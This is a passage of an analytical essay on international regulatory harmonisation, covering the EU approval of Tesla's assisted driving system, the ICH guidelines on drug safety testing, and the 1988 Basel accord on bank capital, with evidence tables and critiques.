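Between steps 3 and 4, this works like mutual recognition, with each government free to refuse. After a successful vote, every country must accept the exemption, which eventually becomes the common rule. An approval by one fairly small country can therefore change what the whole EU requires.

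On 10 April 2026 the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, granted such an approval to Tesla's assisted driving system, then called FSD (Supervised). The car steers, brakes and changes lanes on its own on city streets as well as motorways, where EU law already allowed hands-off assistance. The driver can keep their hands off the wheel but must watch the road and remains legally responsible. By June, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark and Belgium had accepted the Dutch decision, according to Just Auto. In October, Latvia became the tenth country to approve the system.

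In *Article 39*, an online collection of evidence, Tesla makes its case for five exemptions from UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver assistance. Two would let the car start manoeuvres without prompting the driver to put their hands on the wheel, one for highways and one for other roads. Others concern how warnings to an inattentive driver affect manoeuvres, how hard the car may corner, and whether it may exceed the speed limit to keep up with traffic. Tesla argues that detailed rules written for conventional software don't suit a neural network that learns to drive from examples.

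Tesla reports that in North America, cars using the system had 40 to 69 percent fewer major collisions than Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. Its engineers drove 793,000 miles in eight European countries without a collision that Tesla attributes to the system.

These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Drivers decide when to switch the system on, and Tesla acknowledges that its comparison does not account for weather, time of day or traffic density. The European mileage is also too small to measure how often rare events occur. Zero collisions in 793,000 miles is compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with a true rate as high as nearly four collisions per million miles. Tesla also used its own test drivers for those miles.

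RDW tested the system for more than a year and a half on a track and on public roads. It concluded that correct use helps road safety because the system supports drivers. RDW considers it safer than other driver assistance systems because the car monitors the driver continuously and strictly. It also stresses that the American and European versions are not comparable. That is a reason to discount American evidence about the European system, including both the crashes cited against it and Tesla's collision rates cited in its favor.

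The critics' main complaint is that outsiders can't check the Dutch decision. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a research and advocacy group in Brussels, wrote in a letter it drafted for ministers that no public evidence supports RDW's claim of a safety benefit. It said independent research had found no safety gain from this kind of assistance beyond the crash-avoidance equipment that EU law already requires, and that American authorities were investigating the US version for running red lights. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch approval file is sealed. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes emails, obtained by Reuters, in which Tesla pressed RDW to scale back its review and objected to a €365,000 bill. Such pressure would be expected in a race to the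 bottom, but RDW still spent more than eighteen months on its tests.

Monitoring is another weak point. ETSC reports that when a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would analyse safety data from countries that adopt its approval, RDW replied that it would contact a country's authorities if something happened there.

Speed caused the most trouble, because drivers could set the system to go up to 50 percent over the limit. Tesla said drivers need this flexibility when the car misreads a sign or other traffic is going faster. Traficom accepted that the car would not always drive at the higher speed, but noted that the setting also allows deliberate speeding. A Belgian safety group found that the car often exceeded limits and tried to overtake cyclists on streets where this is illegal, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian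 Safety Group Finds* (2026). In September, ETSC asked governments to reject the setting in *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026).

### The December 2026 vote

EU-wide approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the population. Most of the countries that had recognised the Dutch approval are small. Germany and France together have about a third of the EU's population, so they could block the system with a few smaller allies. A failed vote would also cancel the national approvals.

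That gave them bargaining power. Germany said it would vote yes if Tesla changed the product's name and cut the speed margin to 10 percent, according to the Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (凤凰网, 2026). Tesla did both. *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (Lambert, 2026) notes that the system is now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe but keeps its old name in the United States. RDW approved the lower margin on 3 November. The setting now returns to zero every time the car starts, and Tesla has tightened its monitoring of drivers. RDW notified the other countries that had adopted its approval, and Tesla is sending the change to cars as a software update. The objections of Germany and France therefore tightened the system even in countries that had accepted the looser version.

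On 4 December the French transport minister said that France, which had initially opposed Tesla's assisted driving system, would vote to authorize it across the EU. The committee's meeting is dated 15 December in Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). The committee had already discussed the file twice without voting, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) calls a vote at this meeting possible rather than certain. On 2 December the Commission confirmed that it wanted further safety changes before approval, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving* (2026). As of June, Estonia, which had already allowed the system on its own roads, had not decided how it would vote on EU-wide approval.

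## Safety testing of new medicines under the ICH guidelines

Unlike car regulators, drug regulators each decide for themselves whether a company may sell a medicine, so an EU approval does not oblige Japan to allow the same one. Since 1990, they have agreed on the tests a company should finish before it applies. Many of these tests have a length or a size, such as how long dogs receive the drug or how many patients take it for a year, so readers can often compare the agreed figure with what regulators asked for before.

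Drug regulators and the drug industry agree on common testing guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals for Human Use (ICH), called the International Conference on Harmonisation until 2015. Its six founders were the drug regulators of the EU, Japan and the United States and the main drug industry association in each. Companies that wanted to sell a new drug in all three places had been running overlapping studies to satisfy each regulator, and both sides wanted to end that. ICH labels its guidelines by subject: S for safety studies (mostly in animals), E for studies in people, and Q for manufacturing quality.

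### Who decides at each step

After the members choose a topic and set up a working group, a guideline goes through five steps, which ICH's *30th Anniversary Publication* describes.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experts from regulators and industry write a first text | The working group's topic leaders |
| 2a | Members review the text | All members, including industry, by consensus |
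| 2b | The text becomes a draft guideline for public comment | Regulators |
| 3 | Regulators consult the public at home, and the working group revises the text | Regulators and the working group |
| 4 | Members adopt the final guideline | Regulators |
| 5 | The guideline takes effect in each country | Each regulator |

Industry used to have more power in ICH. According to the timeline in *Transnational pharmacogovernance*, the international federation of drug companies originally funded and housed ICH. Company representatives could chair working groups, and industry's votes on a guideline counted as much as the regulators'. Between 2010 and 2012, ICH stopped letting industry members chair the groups. In 2012, its steering committee gave regulators the final say on guidelines.

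Regulators therefore already had the final say before the 2015 reform, which made ICH an association under Swiss law and wrote the rule into its statutes. The reform also opened membership to regulators from other countries and planned to replace industry funding with fees from all members. The Assembly, in which every member sits, tries to reach consensus and votes only if it can't, as Lindström-Gommers, then its chair, explained in *ICH Reform* (2016). Industry members may vote on some matters, but not on adopting guidelines. Their experts remain in the working groups, and they still take part in the consensus at step 2a, so they help to decide which text the regulators vote on.

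The guidelines are not legally binding, so a company can justify a different approach and a regulator can ask for more. But ICH expects its regulatory members to apply the guidelines, and companies plan their studies around them.

### Six, nine or twelve months of dosing

Before patients take a drug for long periods, its developer gives it to two animal species for months and then examines their organs. One species is a rodent, usually the rat, and the other is often the dog. Guideline S4 sets the length of these studies.

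The three regions compared their practices in 1991. Their experts agreed that six months of testing was enough for rodents, but the regions had different rules for the second species. EU law accepted six months and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for twelve, so companies ran studies of both lengths.

Each authority then reviewed its own evidence, and together they examined 16 cases in which they could compare six and twelve months of dosing. ICH's *Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1998) summarises the findings. In some cases the longer study had revealed nothing more. In others the regulators could not agree whether the studies were similar enough to compare. In the rest, an effect absent at six months had appeared by twelve, and the regulators disagreed about how much it mattered for patients. The regulators concluded that a nine-month study "would, or could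 have" detected these effects, and settled on six months for rodents and nine for non-rodents.

This evidence only weakly supports nine months. The regulators had compared six-month studies with twelve-month ones, so they had to infer what a nine-month study would have shown, and an effect that appears between six and twelve months may not appear until the eleventh. The guideline does not list how many cases fell into each group. Nine months is also halfway between the two old figures, where two sides would probably settle if they were bargaining.

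On the position index, nine months scores (9 − 6) ÷ (12 − 6), or 0.5. The EU did not change its position, although this score suggests that both sides moved equally. S4 notes that six-month studies remain acceptable under the EU directive. The same exception appears in a footnote to the tables of a later ICH guideline, M3(R2), reproduced by EUPATI (2015), a European programme that teaches patients about drug development.

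The S4 guideline lists the studies that all three regions will accept, so it sets a maximum for what a regulator normally asks for. A member may accept less, but it has to treat a drug as an exception if it wants more. The table compares this arrangement with the other ways of agreeing on nine months, excluding Japan.

| Arrangement | EU | US | Average | Longest study for a drug sold in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
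| Before S4 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 12 |
| S4 as applied | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 9 |
| Uniform rule of 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Floor of 9 | 9 | 12 | 10.5 | 12 |

All three versions of the agreement score 0.5, but only S4 as applied lowers the average. S4 as applied is also odd given the evidence, because the joint review had found effects that six-month studies missed, yet the authority that accepted six-month studies was the one that did not have to change.

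The FDA kept some discretion to be stricter. In a note to its *Guidance on the Duration of Chronic Toxicity Testing in Animals* (1999), it listed two cases in which twelve months of testing might be more appropriate. One is a drug for long-term use that companies test only in short trials, using a laboratory marker in place of a health outcome, as with some AIDS treatments at the time. The other is the first drug to act on a new molecular target, where nobody has long experience with similar drugs. This second case could cover many of the most novel medicines, so how far the American standard fell depends partly on how often the FDA uses this exception. The agency also listed cases in which six months might be enough, such as migraine drugs taken occasionally and chemotherapy for advanced cancer.

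The change attracted almost no public attention. The FDA published the draft in November 1997 and allowed two months for comments. It received none and adopted the draft unchanged.

### When a drug can skip the two-year rat study

If patients will take a drug for six months or more in total, regulators want to know whether it causes cancer. In the standard test, researchers dose rats for two years, most of a rat's life, and count tumours. Under the 1997 guideline S1B, companies also had to test mice, either for two years or, if the mice were genetically modified, for six months. ICH revised the guideline in August 2022. The addendum, S1B(R1), lets a company argue from other evidence that a rat study would add nothing, as Eglovitch (2022) reported in *ICH signs off on carcinogenicity testing addendum*.

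The position index does not apply to this change, because all the members had been working from the same guideline. None was strictest or weakest, and they lowered the requirement together. The change should be judged by whether the rat studies they gave up were worth doing.

The first evidence that two-year rat studies were not always necessary came largely from industry. In a 2011 analysis of 182 drugs from 13 companies, researchers checked for three warning signs: suspicious tissue changes in shorter rat studies, hormonal effects, and damage to genes. Of the drugs with none of these signs, 82 percent caused no tumours in the two-year study. The researchers doubted that the tumours caused by the other 18 percent were relevant to people. In a later set of 289 drugs, researchers used how each drug works and the tissue changes it caused to identify 92 percent of the drugs that did not cause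 cancer in rats and 98 percent of those that did.

These analyses used results that were already known, which makes prediction easier. ICH therefore ran a forward-looking trial between 2013 and 2020, which the participating regulators describe in *ICH S1 prospective evaluation study* (2024). Companies with a rat study planned or under way predicted what it would show and judged whether it was worth doing. They had to do this before the study reached 18 months (later 14) and without looking at interim results. Regulators from the EU, Japan and the United States, joined later by Canada and Switzerland, reviewed each prediction separately without knowing which company or drug it concerned. According to ICH's 2013 notice, no company would receive a waiver during the trial, so every prediction could be checked against the real results.

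Companies submitted 49 predictions, of which 45 could be compared with a finished rat study. The table groups them by the regulators' judgment before the results were known. The regulators often disagreed, and the two middle rows include drugs for which only some regulators would have skipped the study.

| Regulators' judgment in advance | Drugs | No drug-related tumours | Unclear | Tumours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
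| Study needed, because the risk to people is uncertain | 18 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Study unnecessary, because no tumours are likely | 12 | 9 | 2 | 1 |
| Study unnecessary, because any rat tumours would not apply to people | 12 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Study unnecessary, because the drug very probably causes cancer in people | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The regulators were right about eleven of the twelve drugs they expected to be clean. The twelfth caused uterine cancer in rats at doses only a little above what patients would receive. An earlier six-month study had shown heavier uteruses, but neither the company nor the regulators saw this as a warning at the time. The regulators now do. Twelve drugs are too few to show how often such misses would happen. The 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from well under 1 percent to about 38 percent.

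Predicting which tumours would appear worked less well. Several drugs caused tumour types that nobody had expected, including a leukaemia in one case. The regulators did not count these against the method because they appeared either at very high doses (66 times patients' exposure in the leukaemia case) or through mechanisms the regulators considered specific to rats. They may be right, but the same people judged the predictions and decided which unexpected tumours counted.

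The regulators were much more cautious than the companies. The companies thought the rat study unnecessary on safety grounds for 31 of the 45 drugs. Of these, all the regulators agreed on 12, some agreed on another 12, and none agreed on the remaining 7. The headline figure, that 27 percent of rat studies could be avoided, comes from the 12 of 45 drugs on which all the regulators agreed. Companies chose which drugs to submit, and ICH had told them it particularly wanted cases where the study looked unnecessary, so the share among all new drugs could well be lower.

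Unanimity matters because each regulator makes its own decision. If the FDA accepts a company's argument for skipping the rat study and the Japanese regulator does not, the company still has to run the study to sell in Japan. The most cautious regulator therefore sets the requirement for a drug that will be sold in every market. This resembles the California effect, except that it works drug by drug.

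To skip the two-year study under the addendum, a company has to assemble evidence on six points: the biology of the drug's target, its effects on other targets, tissue changes in the shorter animal studies, hormonal effects, damage to genes, and effects on the immune system. If the evidence on any point leaves doubt, the company can run a narrower experiment to settle it or do the two-year study.

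### How many patients before approval

Guideline E1, dated October 1994, covers how many people should take a drug before approval, and for how long, if the drug is meant for long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. According to FDA's *Guideline on the Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), about 1,500 people in total should have taken the drug, including those who took it briefly. Some 300 to 600 should have taken it for six months and 100 for a year.

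The number of patients tested determines how rare a side effect trials can reliably detect. If a side effect strikes each patient with probability p, the chance that none of n patients has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3 ÷ n, the highest rate that is still plausible when no cases appear. For 100 patients it is 3 percent, the figure the guideline uses. For 300 it is 1 percent, and for 1,500 it is 0.2 percent. A drug that seriously harmed one patient in fifty within a year would produce no cases among 100 patients about 13 percent of the time. According to the guideline, the choice of 100 is largely a matter of judgment, and trials are not expected to reveal harms rarer than one in a thousand.

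E1 was a shallow agreement in the sense of Downs and colleagues, because the members did not have to change much to agree on it. Japan had been accepting between 500 and 1,500 patients, because it also requires companies to monitor a drug after launch, and E1 left that range in place. The United States and Japan required the one-year data before approval, but the EU allowed companies to submit them afterwards. The total number of patients was also close to what companies already tested. *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* (Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of successful British applications from 1987 to 1989, in which the median was 1,480 people.

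Compliance is therefore weak evidence of the guideline's effect, but it still shows whether regulators hold companies to the text. Duijnhoven and colleagues checked drugs that the EU approved between 2000 and 2010. Bouwman, Leufkens and colleagues (2026), in *Safety population size and duration of exposure prior to approval*, did the same for 2011 to 2023 and found that far fewer drugs met the six-month numbers. The first three rows below are their results for drugs meant for long-term use, excluding those for rare diseases. The last three rows are calculated from the counts in both papers.

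| | Approved 2000–2010 | Approved 2011–2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs for long-term use | 84 | 154 |
| Met the six-month recommendation | 82% | 54% |
| Met the twelve-month recommendation | 80% | 73% |
| Six-month figure missing from the public assessment | 7% | 37% |
| At least 300 patients for six months, where the figure is public | 92% | 86% |
| At least 100 patients for a year, where the figure is public | 95% | 96% |

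Most of the apparent fall comes from missing figures. The EU's public assessments more often leave out the number of patients treated for six months, and a drug without that number can't count as meeting the recommendation. Where the figures are available, compliance has barely changed.

The larger change concerns drugs for rare diseases, called orphan medicines, which rose from 20 percent of new drugs in the first period to 35 percent in the second. Of the 101 orphan drugs for long-term use in the second period, one met the six-month numbers, though more than half of the assessments lacked the figure. E1 allows smaller numbers when few people have the disease, so these approvals do not breach it. But the median number of people who had taken a new drug before it reached the market was about 1,900 in 2011 and has generally stayed below 900 since 2017, although the text of E1 is unchanged.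 Regulators make up for some of this by requiring more monitoring after launch, which they did for 82 percent of the drugs in the second period.

Duijnhoven and colleagues think E1 has always called for too few long-term patients. They would raise the number to between 1,000 and 1,500, while accepting that this could delay new drugs. Their example is rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug that the EU suspended after an analysis of many trials linked it to heart attacks. Detecting the added risk in a single trial would have taken about 30,000 patients in each group, far more than they propose, so their proposal would help mainly with more common harms that take time to appear.

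### The charge that ICH loosened toxicology

John Abraham, a sociologist at the University of Sussex, and Tim Reed studied ICH's early work through documents and interviews. In *Reshaping the carcinogenic risk assessment of medicines* (2003), they conclude that ICH's cancer-testing guidelines sped up drug development at the expense of safety. They suggest that ICH may be "converting permissive regulatory practices of the past into new scientific standards." They add that many of the regulators' expert advisers seem to have accepted ICH's conclusions uncritically.

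ICH's supporters said lighter testing would benefit patients by getting innovative drugs to them sooner. Abraham and Reed, in *Progress, innovation and regulatory science in drug development*, argue that this claim has no valid technical basis and that regulators and large companies used it to legitimise a "lowering and loosening" of toxicology. Abraham (2007), in *Drug Trials and Evidence Bases in International Regulatory Context*, extends the criticism to clinical trials, arguing that the standards for good evidence about drugs are not themselves based on good evidence and that commercial interests have shaped them.

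The regulated companies paid for ICH in the 1990s and voted on its rules. This gave industry the opportunity to weaken the rules, which makes it plausible that it did so but does not prove it. ICH's defenders reply that the tests it dropped gave regulators little useful information and used animals, money and time. If so, a shorter list of tests could protect patients just as well, and patients with no good treatment would gain from faster approval.

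The critics' point about a thin evidence base fits the S4 guideline well, and the reply to it is weak. The regulators' own review found effects that six months of dosing missed, and the regulators could not agree whether those effects mattered. That uncertainty is a poor reason to shorten the longer study and an even worse reason to keep the six-month rule.

The evidence that ICH does not simply do what companies ask is much stronger for the rat study. The regulators committed themselves to predictions before they saw the results, kept requiring the old test while they checked those predictions, and turned down many of the companies' requests. To protect confidential data, they also kept the working group's industry members out of discussions of individual drugs. But the trial began ten years after Abraham and Reed's 2003 paper, and after regulators had taken the final say, so it does not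 justify how ICH made its earlier decisions.

ICH has added requirements as well as removed them. In the mid-2000s it wrote a guideline on planning how to monitor a drug's risks after launch, which the EU put into law in 2005. *Transnational pharmacogovernance* treats this guideline as the point where ICH moved from aligning existing rules to creating new ones.

### Evidence that would separate looser from better targeted

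A test is worth keeping if its result would change what a regulator does, for instance by leading it to refuse the drug, lower the dose or add a warning. Extra findings alone don't justify a longer test, because a twelve-month study will nearly always find something that a nine-month study does not. For S4, companies that still run twelve-month studies under the FDA's exceptions could examine some of the animals at nine months. Regulators could then decide what they would do based on the nine-month results, before seeing the twelve-month ones. If the later results almost never changed those decisions, the extra three months would be unnecessary.

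The rat study needs a similar check, now that companies can skip it. Regulators could pick a small random sample of the drugs that qualify for a waiver and require the study anyway. This would remove the bias from companies choosing their own cases and give a better estimate of the miss rate than one drug in twelve. It would also use more animals, which the reform was partly meant to avoid.

Data on harm to patients would be the most convincing evidence but the slowest to gather. Researchers could compare how often regulators withdraw or add serious warnings to drugs that had shorter animal testing and drugs that had longer testing. However, cancers can take decades to develop, and drugs approved in different years differ in many other ways, so a modest rise in harm could go unnoticed.

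Two other signs are already available. One is whether ICH replaced the testing it dropped. S1B(R1) requires evidence on six points in place of the rat study, while S4 requires nothing in place of the three months it cut. The other is whether ICH raises its requirements as readily as it lowers them. It spent seven years testing whether companies could skip the rat study, but it has not updated E1 since 1995, even though Duijnhoven and colleagues proposed higher patient numbers more than a decade ago. The new monitoring rules may partly explain this, because regulators now expect to learn more after launch.

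### Countries outside the founding regions

ICH guidelines have raised requirements in most countries outside the founding members. The founders already had large regulators and modern factories, so the quality guidelines reflect what rich countries could afford. A country with simpler rules that adopts them has to raise its requirements to the founders' level, whether or not its manufacturers can meet them.

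ICH worried public health groups from early on. According to the DND Working Group's *The globalisation of regulatory requirements*, a paper published by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), developing countries had no part in writing the rules. The group thought the main motive was industry's need to sell new drugs faster, in more markets and at lower cost, and it described the result as a "creeping privatization" of international regulation. It also compared ICH's quality guidelines with those of the World Health Organization (WHO) to see what adopting the ICH guidelines would mean for poorer countries. The group did not oppose strict rules as such, and credited sound regulation with making the drug advances of the twentieth century possible.

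Tighter quality rules can make medicines less available. If a regulator adopts them, a factory that makes an old, cheap antibiotic for its home market may have to buy new equipment and run more tests. If the antibiotic earns too little to pay for them, the factory may stop making it, and patients then lose a medicine that may have been good enough. The WHO raised this concern in a 2002 report on countries outside ICH, warning that losing essential medicines could do more harm than the hypothetical risk from failing to meet ICH standards. Substandard medicines also kill people, so whether tighter rules help patients depends on how bad the old product was and whether another supplier steps in. Data on factory closures, prices and failed quality tests before and after a country adopts the guidelines would help to settle this.

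Since 2015 these countries have been able to join ICH and vote, but a regulator must have implemented three guidelines before it applies, according to Lindström-Gommers. Q1 covers stability testing, in which companies store samples under controlled conditions to show how long a drug lasts. Q7 covers the manufacture of active ingredients, and E6 covers the conduct of clinical trials. Applicants must also have attended meetings and sent experts to working groups. Observers have no such duties, so a country can follow the work without changing its rules.

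Nigeria and South Africa became ICH members in November 2025, according to SBE News (2025), a Nigerian outlet. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026) lists 25 members and 43 observers as of June 2026, including Pakistan and New Zealand as new observers. The new members can vote on future guidelines, which partly answers the complaint about exclusion, though they had no say in the ones they had to adopt to join.

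Two of those three entry guidelines have just changed. ICH adopted a new version of E6, E6(R3), in January 2025 and completed it in June 2026 with a second annex. The annex covers trials that take place partly outside clinics, trials built into ordinary medical care, and trials that use data from sources such as health records. Eglovitch (2026), in *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines*, reports that the final text lets patients give consent over a video call and requires the company to make sure that any outside data are fit for the purpose. Video consent makes trials easier to run, while the duty to check data adds work, and E6 has no common measure for comparing the two effects.

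The new version of Q1 came out on 26 November 2026, according to RAPS's *ICH adopts Q1 guideline on stability testing* (2026), and regulators can now implement it. Nigeria and South Africa had to apply the old version to become members and will be expected to adopt the new one a year after joining.

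## The 1988 Basel accord on bank capital

In July 1988 the central banks and bank supervisors of twelve countries agreed on a minimum level of capital for international banks. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988) sets the minimum at 8 percent of a bank's assets, with each asset weighted by its risk.

The Basel Committee is named after the Swiss city where it meets. Its members in 1988 came from Luxembourg and the Group of Ten (G10), which consists of eleven rich countries despite its name. The accord is not a treaty, so each member had to put it into its own rules. American agencies finalised theirs in 1989, according to *General Risk-Based Capital Rules*, and the European Community wrote the accord into its directives the same year.

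### Capital, risk weights and the 8 percent minimum

Capital is the part of a bank's funding that absorbs losses before depositors do. A bank that lends $100 using $95 from depositors and $5 from shareholders can lose $5 before its depositors are at risk.

The accord measures capital against risk-weighted assets, because a bank that holds government bonds needs less capital than one that lends to companies. In the table, a hypothetical bank has assets of $1,000 million.

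| Asset | Amount ($ million) | Weight | Weighted amount ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash and bonds of rich-country governments | 140 | 0% | 0 |
| Loans to banks in rich countries | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Home mortgages | 360 | 50% | 180 |
| Loans to companies | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | | 600 |

(National supervisors could use a fifth weight, 10 percent, for some lending to governments and public bodies.)

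The bank needs capital equal to 8 percent of its $600 million in risk-weighted assets, or $48 million. At least half must be core capital (tier 1), which consists of shareholders' equity and published reserves. The rest (tier 2) can include subordinated debt, which a failed bank repays only after it has paid its depositors. Suppose the bank has $36 million of core capital and $12 million of subordinated debt. It meets the 8 percent requirement, although its capital is only 4.8 percent of its unweighted assets.

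The bank can raise this ratio without new capital. If it moves $100 million from company loans into government bonds, its weighted assets fall to $500 million and the ratio rises to 9.6 percent. In this case the higher ratio reflects a real reduction in risk.

### From deadlock to agreement

Before the accord, members' capital rules differed in form as well as level. *Capital Requirements and Bank Behaviour* (Jackson, Furfine and colleagues, 1999), a review of the accord by a Basel Committee working group, reports that US regulators introduced formal minimums in 1981. These were 6.5 percent for regional banks and 7 percent for community banks, but the biggest multinational banks had no formal minimum. Britain had no legal minimum ratio, and the Bank of England judged each bank's capital for itself. German banks could lend up to 18 times their own funds, which implies a ratio of about 5.6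 percent. Each country also counted different things as capital, so a position index for the old requirements would mean little.

In 1984 a working group found a way to compare banks' actual capital across countries. Genschel and Plümper (1997) report in *Regulatory Competition and International Cooperation* that Swiss banks had capital of about 7 percent of assets, while French banks had less than 2 percent. The comparison made agreement harder because it showed how much some members would have to change. Germany and Switzerland argued that their own rules were adequate and that the others should act.

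The pressure for an agreement came from the United States. In 1982 Mexico announced that it could not pay its foreign lenders, which threatened banks around the world. Congress then asked for a review of capital requirements and for international convergence, because it feared stricter rules at home would put American banks at a disadvantage. In May 1984 Continental Illinois, one of the country's largest banks, collapsed. Congress wanted safer banks, while the American Bankers Association said it would oppose any attempt to raise standards in the United States alone.

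Japanese banks were the main worry, as they operated with much less capital and were winning business abroad. They controlled about an eighth of all US banking assets, according to Amrein's *How Banking Crises Drive Capital Regulation* (2024). In 1984 Paul Volcker, chairman of the Federal Reserve, proposed a common capital minimum of 5 percent of unweighted assets, but the other central bank governors rejected it. By early 1986 participants in the Basel talks openly doubted that they would ever agree on a standard.

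The Federal Reserve bypassed the Basel Committee by approaching the Bank of England in July 1986, and in January 1987 the two announced a common standard they had negotiated in secret. Most of the committee's other members were outraged. But the deal carried an implicit threat that foreign banks might have to meet the new standard to operate in New York and London, and no international bank could give up either. Japan, which had seven of the world's ten largest banks and was already in a trade dispute with the United States, accepted the proposal with some revisions. Once the three largest financial centres had agreed in late summer, the remaining members could only join or stay out, and the committee had a draft by December.

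This resembles the California effect, except that the large markets were not the strictest. Swiss banks could already meet the proposed standard comfortably, while many American and British banks could meet it only if subordinated debt counted as capital.

The final level of 8 percent was also lower than earlier proposals within the committee, which according to Amrein were 10 percent in 1985 and 9 percent in 1987. The economic historian Charles Goodhart argues that 8 percent "emerged naturally" because most banks already had between 7 and 10 percent. If so, the accord was shallow for most banks in the sense of Downs and colleagues, and it mainly required change from France and Japan, whose banks had too little capital.

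West Germany was reluctant for a different reason. Kemmerer's *A Lost Game of Bank Bargains* (2023) shows from archives that German officials regulated mostly through gentlemen's agreements with the banks, which could quietly cover losses from hidden reserves. Uniform international ratios would have forced costly changes to a system its officials thought was working.

### Prudence or redistribution

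Kapstein (1989), in *Resolving the regulator's dilemma*, explains the accord mainly as cooperation to make banks safer. Banks had invented new instruments and spread across borders faster than national regulators could follow, and governments were learning more about the risks. The dilemma is that a regulator who makes its banks hold more capital may lose business to countries that don't. A common rule lets every government have safer banks without that loss.

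Oatley and Nabors (1998) argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* that the accord offered no joint gains. In their account, American voters wanted safer banks and bankers objected to the cost, and politicians satisfied both with an international rule that shifted income from Japanese banks to American ones. Other governments agreed only after the United States used its market power to prevent them from keeping the old arrangement.

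The order of events supports parts of both accounts. Banks had become more fragile. American banks' capital had been falling relative to their assets since the 1960s, and the Mexican crisis and the failure of Continental Illinois came before the American campaign. But shared concern about safety can't explain why the Federal Reserve needed a secret deal and a threat. The accord lists both aims, a sounder banking system and less competitive inequality between countries. A government can want safer banks and also want its rivals to bear the cost, so the question is who bore that cost.

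Two studies of share prices found no sign that investors expected the accord to transfer income away from Japanese banks. Wagster (1996), in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks*, studied the shares of 57 banks from seven countries around eighteen announcements between January 1987 and July 1988. Shareholders of Japanese banks gained 31.63 percent, and the effect on banks elsewhere was not statistically significant. An earlier study by Wagster and two colleagues, which used fewer banks and announcements, found losses for American, British and Canadian banks and no clear effect on Japanese ones. The size of the Japanese gain is therefore uncertain.

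### What counted as capital

Japan's banks had bought large amounts of shares in other companies decades earlier and still recorded them at the purchase price. By the late 1980s these shares were worth far more. The accord let banks count 45 percent of the unrealised gain as tier 2 capital, excluding the rest to allow for tax and the risk that prices would fall. A bank that had paid $100 million for shares now worth $500 million could therefore count $180 million as capital without selling shares or raising money. The committee refused to treat hidden gains on bank buildings the same way.

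In 1988 unrealised gains on shares made up 93 percent of Japanese banks' tier 2 capital, according to Jackson and colleagues. Since tier 2 could supply up to half of the total requirement, the concession allowing these gains to count greatly reduced what the banks would have to raise. That may be why investors welcomed the accord. Wagster instead offers a political explanation. Japanese banks had captured more than a third of international lending, and the accord in effect accepted that share and calmed foreign hostility. In Wagster's view, this was worth more to the banks than the cost of some extra capital.

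Other members secured treatment that suited their own banks. Subordinated debt mattered most to the United States and Britain, and hidden reserves had counted as capital in Switzerland since 1961. One country, which the accord does not name, formally stated that it wanted only core capital to count. Counting more kinds of capital lowered the requirement in practice, so the 8 percent figure overstates how strict the agreement was.

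Even an equal capital ratio would not have put banks on equal terms. One study that Jackson and colleagues cite estimated that between 1984 and 1990 a large American bank paid 12.0 percent a year for equity, after inflation, and a Japanese bank paid 3.2 percent. At those rates, an extra $100 million of equity cost the American bank $12 million a year and the Japanese bank about $3 million.

The concession later hurt the banks that had wanted it. Japanese share prices began falling in 1990, and by 1992 unrealised gains made up only 40 percent of tier 2 capital. The banks cut their international lending by 10 percent in 1993 and by 18 percent in 1994. US branches of Japanese banks with weaker capital ratios lent less for commercial property. Japanese banks thus gave up business abroad, as Oatley and Nabors say Washington intended, but largely because of the stock market crash.

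### What happened to capital ratios

Banks had until the end of 1992 to reach 8 percent, with an interim target of 7.25 percent at the end of 1990. The table summarises the average ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets for major banks in each member country, as given in the review by Jackson and colleagues.

| | 1988 | 1992 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all countries | 9.3% | 9.6% | 11.2% |
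| Lowest country | 6.8% | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| Highest country | 11.9% | 11.5% | 13.8% |
| Standard deviation, in percentage points | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The lowest national average rose by two percentage points before the deadline, which is what a binding minimum should produce. The overall average rose by only 0.3 points over the same period. Most of its increase came after 1992, when the accord required no further increase, so something else probably drove much of it.

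Jackson and colleagues would not credit the whole increase to the accord. Investors were also pressing banks to hold more capital. Economic conditions matter too, since banks can raise money easily in a boom and make fewer loans in a slump. The United States passed a tougher banking law in 1991, and its examiners may have become stricter around the same time. Above all, researchers had no comparable group of banks not subject to the accord. They could compare banks near the minimum with banks far above it, but a weak bank might rebuild its capital even if regulators didn't require it.

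Regulation and market pressure are also hard to separate because the accord probably increased that pressure. It gave investors a single measure for comparing banks from different countries. Genschel and Plümper note that rating agencies adopted this measure and that banks with little capital then paid more to borrow from other banks. The standard spread well beyond the committee in this way, and around 100 countries had adopted it by 1999.

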